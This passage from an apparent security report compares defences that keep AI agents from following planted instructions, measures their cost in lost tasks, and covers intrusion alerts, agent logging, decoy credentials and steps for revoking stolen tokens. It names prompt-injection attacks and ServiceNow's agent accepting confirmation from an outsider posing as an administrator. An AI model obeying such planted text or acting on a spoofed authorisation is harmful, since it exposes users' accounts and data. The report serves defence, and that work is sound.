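| Progent | A list of permissions | 4.85% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A plan of which tool calls depend on which | 3.12% | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | An expected sequence of calls and a checklist | 1.54% | 35.7% | 28,100 |
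| CaMeL | A program | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan, but not the rules that limit it | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL cut successful attacks from 2,322 to 20 but also reduced completed tasks by more than half. Small models often wrote programs that wouldn't run, and one did so 68% of the time. By contrast, attacks got through when Progent's permission list was wrong.

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, the stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost fewer tasks than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any model will still lose some tasks, because the planning model writes the program before the agent has found anything. If the invoice turns out to refer to an attachment, the agent can't open it unless the program allowed for that.

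*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that CaMeL also increased the models' output about 35-fold, from 13,120 to 456,105 tokens, on 17 tasks in which agents operated a computer screen. The total charge was still only $5.40, about 32 cents a task.

CapLite lets an agent change something only if the user's request names the person, account or object concerned. It classifies tools by fixed rules that the model can't loosen. If Ruth asks the agent to pay whoever sent the latest invoice, CapLite has to ask her to confirm the recipient. The test counted such questions as failures, which explains a small part of CapLite's low completion rate. CapLite doesn't control the wording of messages, so planted text could still affect what an email says.

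CaMeL and CapLite both trust the user's request. An intruder signed in as Ruth can name their own bank account in the request, and CapLite will treat it as the recipient she chose.

### Noticing an intruder

Alerts can catch an intruder who has a valid login. Vectra AI's *Suspicious Copilot for M365 Access* describes an alert that goes off when someone uses Copilot from a place unusual for the user or the firm. Employees on business trips will set it off too, so Vectra AI suggests looking for other signs that an intruder has taken over the account.

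Splunk's *Suspicious Microsoft 365 Copilot Activities* lists eight alerts. Four are meant to detect attempts to bypass the assistant's safeguards, but an intruder asking ordinary questions as Ruth doesn't need to bypass them. The other four cover unusual locations, unusual patterns of use, failed sign-ins and devices that break company rules. Neither company publishes detection rates.

False alarms are a serious problem even for a good alert. Suppose a firm has 200 staff and intruders take over two accounts a year. If each employee innocently triggers the alert twice a year, the firm gets 400 false alarms. Even if the alert catches both intruders, only about one alarm in 200 is real. The firm could limit its response to alarms with a second sign, such as a new rule that diverts mail. If that sign appears in 1% of the false alarms and half of the real ones, the firm would respond to four false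 alarms and one real one, but miss the other intruder.

Agents make the problem worse because their normal work resembles an intruder's. An agent may sign in from a data centre, work all night and read hundreds of files in a few minutes. Kolhe makes this point about the Drift thefts, where the tokens were valid and the activity looked like ordinary automation.

Better logs make the two easier to tell apart. Each entry should record the agent, the user it was working for, the task and the permission it used. Kolhe imagines an auditor asking why an agent opened customer data on day 45 when its task had ended on day 10 and the employee had left on day 30. The auditor couldn't find out from a log that records only a valid token. In AgentCap, the code that approves or refuses an action also writes the log entry, which prevents gaps between what the system did and what it recorded.

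A decoy credential is a fake key that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it is a strong sign of an intruder. If a folder contains nine real keys and three decoys, a thief who tries them in random order will use an average of 2.25 real keys before reaching a decoy, and has about a 75% chance of reaching one within four attempts. Decoys give the firm an early warning but don't prevent the first thefts. They require little beyond the effort of making them look real.

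Decoy credentials work only if the thief tries them. The intruder in the Drift case tested a key that no longer worked, and the same behaviour would set off a decoy. The agent in GitGuardian's experiment declined to use the credentials it found, so decoys would have raised no alarm. Decoy documents suit firms with AI assistants less well, because an assistant may open one while answering an innocent question and set off a false alarm.

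### What to cancel first

After a theft, the order of repairs matters because some steps undo others. The incidents at Drift, METR, ConnectWise and Cloudflare suggest this sequence:

1. Cancel the stolen tokens and grants at the service that accepts them. A new password doesn't end access for applications that run on servers, and deleting a leaked key from a file doesn't cancel it.
2. Start with any credential that can create others, such as an agent blueprint's. If it still works, the intruder can replace whatever the firm cancels.
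3. Look for access that the intruder added. METR's intruder put their own login on the server, and the ConnectWise group created secrets valid until 2028.
4. Make sure the intruder is out of the vendor's systems before issuing new tokens. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift 16 days before the intrusion ended, so the intruder may have had access to the new tokens too.
5. Search the stolen data for other credentials and cancel those. Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens this way.

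A large firm would do several of these at once. Cancelling everything immediately is safest but stops legitimate work, so a firm needs to know beforehand which services depend on each credential. Even a quick response can't reverse what an intruder has already done. He and Yu point out that cancelling a permission doesn't recall a request the gateway has already sent.

### Official guidance and the tests behind it

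Much official guidance predates AI agents or deals with them only partly. In 2020 the US standards agency NIST published a "zero trust" design, which tells organisations to treat every person and program as untrusted by default. KedgeFlow follows this design in separating access decisions from their enforcement, but Noyan notes that the NIST design contains no threat model for AI agents. CISA's 2026 guide to insider threats discusses AI mainly as a way to deceive staff. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that intruders' agent frameworks may become harder to notice, which is a reason to invest in alerts now.

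*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives more specific advice on least privilege for agents. It recommends that developers set permissions for the current task, check each tool call before it runs, and limit how often an agent can make requests. It also recommends that firms deploying agents require fresh authorisation for anything outside the agent's scope, and that cloud platforms isolate agents and restrict their access to files and networks.

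Noyan's experiment supports setting permissions for each task, but it used an invented company and left many tasks without all the permissions they needed. The evidence for checking each tool call is stronger, because both CapLite and AgentCap stopped planted instructions on public benchmarks. None of these experiments measured the effect of limiting an agent's request rate. Asking for fresh authorisation has worked badly in at least one real product, ServiceNow's agent, which would accept confirmation from an outsider posing as an administrator. The confirmation has to come from a different person or through a different login.

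Regulation may eventually require some of these defences. Kolhe expected the EU's AI Act to make firms prove, from 2 August 2026, that each action by an AI was authorised when it was taken. That is a broad reading of the Act's article on human oversight of high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
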